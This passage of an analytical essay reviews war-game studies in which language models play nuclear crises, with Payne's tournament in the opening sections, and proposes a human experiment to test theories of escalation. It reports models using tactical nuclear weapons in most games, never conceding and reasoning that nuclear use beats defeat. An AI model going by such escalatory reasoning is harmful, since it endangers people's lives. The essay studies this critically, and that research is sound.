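At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. The only exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which lasted 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. In 76 percent of games, a model threatened strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly. The other side de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves, which included threats and alerts as well as actual use.

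Deadlines had the largest effect on GPT-5.2. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. It lost all four open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. On the last turn of one contest over mineral deposits, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous, "but the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

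That resembles prospect theory, in which people gamble to avoid a certain loss, but a player maximizing expected value would do the same with no later turn in which to recover. Payne also concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of their scenarios. The open-ended games were about alliances and shifts in power, while the games with deadlines included one in which the enemy was preparing a nuclear strike and another, with instructions that "all options must be considered", in which it planned to overthrow the government.

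The rules encouraged escalation too. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough gain won the game. Threats of strategic attack counted for much less until someone had used a nuclear weapon. The models received verbal descriptions of the actions without their scores, but they could observe the changes in territory. In the base case the leader loses 100 in a nuclear war, whereas a player in Payne's game could use nuclear weapons and win.

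Two of Payne's scenarios resemble an AGI race because they set a rising power against a declining one. In each of those games, he found models arguing that they should act before the balance shifted. But the models were partly repeating the theory they had been given. According to the declining state's instructions, defeat "would signal terminal decline", and Claude, playing the rising state, justified a bold opening by citing the scenario's description of an opportunity that might not return.

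Payne's simulation also bears on the organisational model, because the program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one to represent accidents or disobedience. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. In two of those cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action and the program escalated it. Gemini chose the third deliberately, so only that war would have happened with perfectly obedient forces. These cases show how much an analyst can miss by looking only at what leaders choose, but they don't indicate how often real forces disobey, because Payne set the accident rate himself, at 5 to 15 percent.

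### What the models' choices say about people

A language model learns from human writing, including decades of strategic literature in which authors discuss nuclear use in a detached tone. Further training then changes which answers it tends to give. Its choices in a crisis game are therefore evidence about that model, its training and its instructions, but only weak evidence about a president, who has a family and a city to lose and has probably read little of that literature. In the same alliance scenario with the same forces, Claude and Gemini reached strategic nuclear threats while two copies of GPT-5.2 stayed far below them, so at most one of those results can resemble what a given human leader would do.

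Direct comparisons with people also count against treating the models as stand-ins for them. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Human leaders have not used nuclear weapons since 1945. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev, and that 80 years may also be too short a record to show how people behave under the worst pressure.

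Even the claim that language models escalate readily depends on the game. League and Dawson gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers and let them set their own aims and write their own moves. The players avoided war, even when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When that side was told to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear weapons were soon used. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and don't know whether the objective or the free choice of moves explains why their first two results differ from Payne's. Still, nuclear weapons were used only in the version that assigned one side a goal, which is a good reason to check what goal any simulated leader was given.

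In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay argues for using language-model simulations alongside human exercises. Keay gave a language model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from war games, then ran hundreds of simulated conflicts, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear weapons tended to appear when a side was about to lose the regional war, well before its national survival was in doubt. Keay reached similar conclusions from tabletop exercises with people.

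If Keay is right, analysts of an AGI race may be wrong to expect nuclear use only from a state that faces subordination, because a limited conventional strike that starts to go badly could also lead to it. However, the agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model's source material included lessons from war games and the same researcher drew the conclusions from both. Keay presents the simulations as a way to explore paths to escalation, not to predict which one a government will take, and they seem useful for that.

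Matlin (2026) is stricter, arguing in *Position* that nobody should use a war game run with language models to inform policy or crisis response without an auditable case that doing so is safe. One danger is that a model's words can determine both what a player attempts and what then happens in the simulated world. If the same kind of model plays both the general and the umpire, a plan may succeed simply because its wording matches what the umpire model associates with successful plans.

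### A game that could tell the four models apart

A better test would keep the military facts the same and change one thing about the leader's situation at a time. Suppose each country is a team of five people who share a fund equally. If the leader waits, the fund ends at $60. An attack either succeeds, which leaves $100, or brings nuclear war, which leaves nothing. These amounts are the base case's values in dollars. Using money also answers O'Neill's objection that calling a leader risk-seeking requires an independent measure of the stakes.

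Each leader states the highest risk of nuclear war at which they would attack. A computer then draws a risk at random and launches the attack only if that risk is below the stated limit, so leaders gain nothing by misstating their true limit. A leader who maximises the fund's expected value should answer 40 percent in every version of the game. The designer makes three changes to the game, separately and in combination.

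| What the designer changes | Model that predicts an effect | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
| The fund starts at $60 with a chance to win $40, instead of at $100 with $40 about to be lost | Prospect theory | The war threshold falls from 0.49 to 0.14 |
| The leader's private $20 bonus, otherwise guaranteed, is lost if the country declines or nuclear war breaks out | Domestic politics | The threshold rises from 0.40 to 0.50, or to 0.70 if the leader cares only about their own pay |
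| Players with their own rewards report the risks and carry out orders, instead of a computer that does both exactly | Organisational model | Attacks go ahead at risks above the leader's own threshold |

The first change alters only the starting point and leaves every final sum the same. The second separates the leader's interest from the country's. A leader who thinks only of the team ignores the bonus, while a selfish leader compares a $12 share after decline with $40 after a successful attack.

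For the third change, the leader sets a threshold first and then decides from the officials' reports. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that the rival would retaliate, and five military procedures each add an independent 5 percent risk of accidental war. The total risk is about 42 percent. Officials who are rewarded when their unit takes part in an attack may report only the 25 percent, and a leader with a threshold of 40 percent would then order an attack that they would have refused with full information. If the team behaved as a unitary state, the officials would report all the risks.

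Reliably detecting the bonus's 10-point effect would take roughly 100 leaders under each bonus rule, or 1,000 people in teams of five, if leaders' thresholds typically differ from the average by about 25 percentage points. Detecting the much larger effect of the starting point would take only about ten leaders on each side. Language models could play the game thousands of times beforehand to expose confusing rules, but their thresholds couldn't replace those of people.

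None of the games described above makes all three changes while holding the military facts constant. Payne's tournament comes closest in what it includes, namely threatened regimes, deadlines and disobedient forces, but it changes several of these at once. League and Dawson changed one thing at a time, but used AI players and too few runs. Sheffer and Loewen's experiment with elected politicians came close to making the first two changes, but the choice was about a disease and no officials came between the politicians' decision and its result.

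Even a well-run test would not show when a real leader would go to war, because losing $100 is very different from losing a country. But it could show which of the three changes affects players' decisions most when everything else stays the same. Former ministers, generals and intelligence officials would make better players than students, especially in the third version, because they know how officials soften reports before passing them up.
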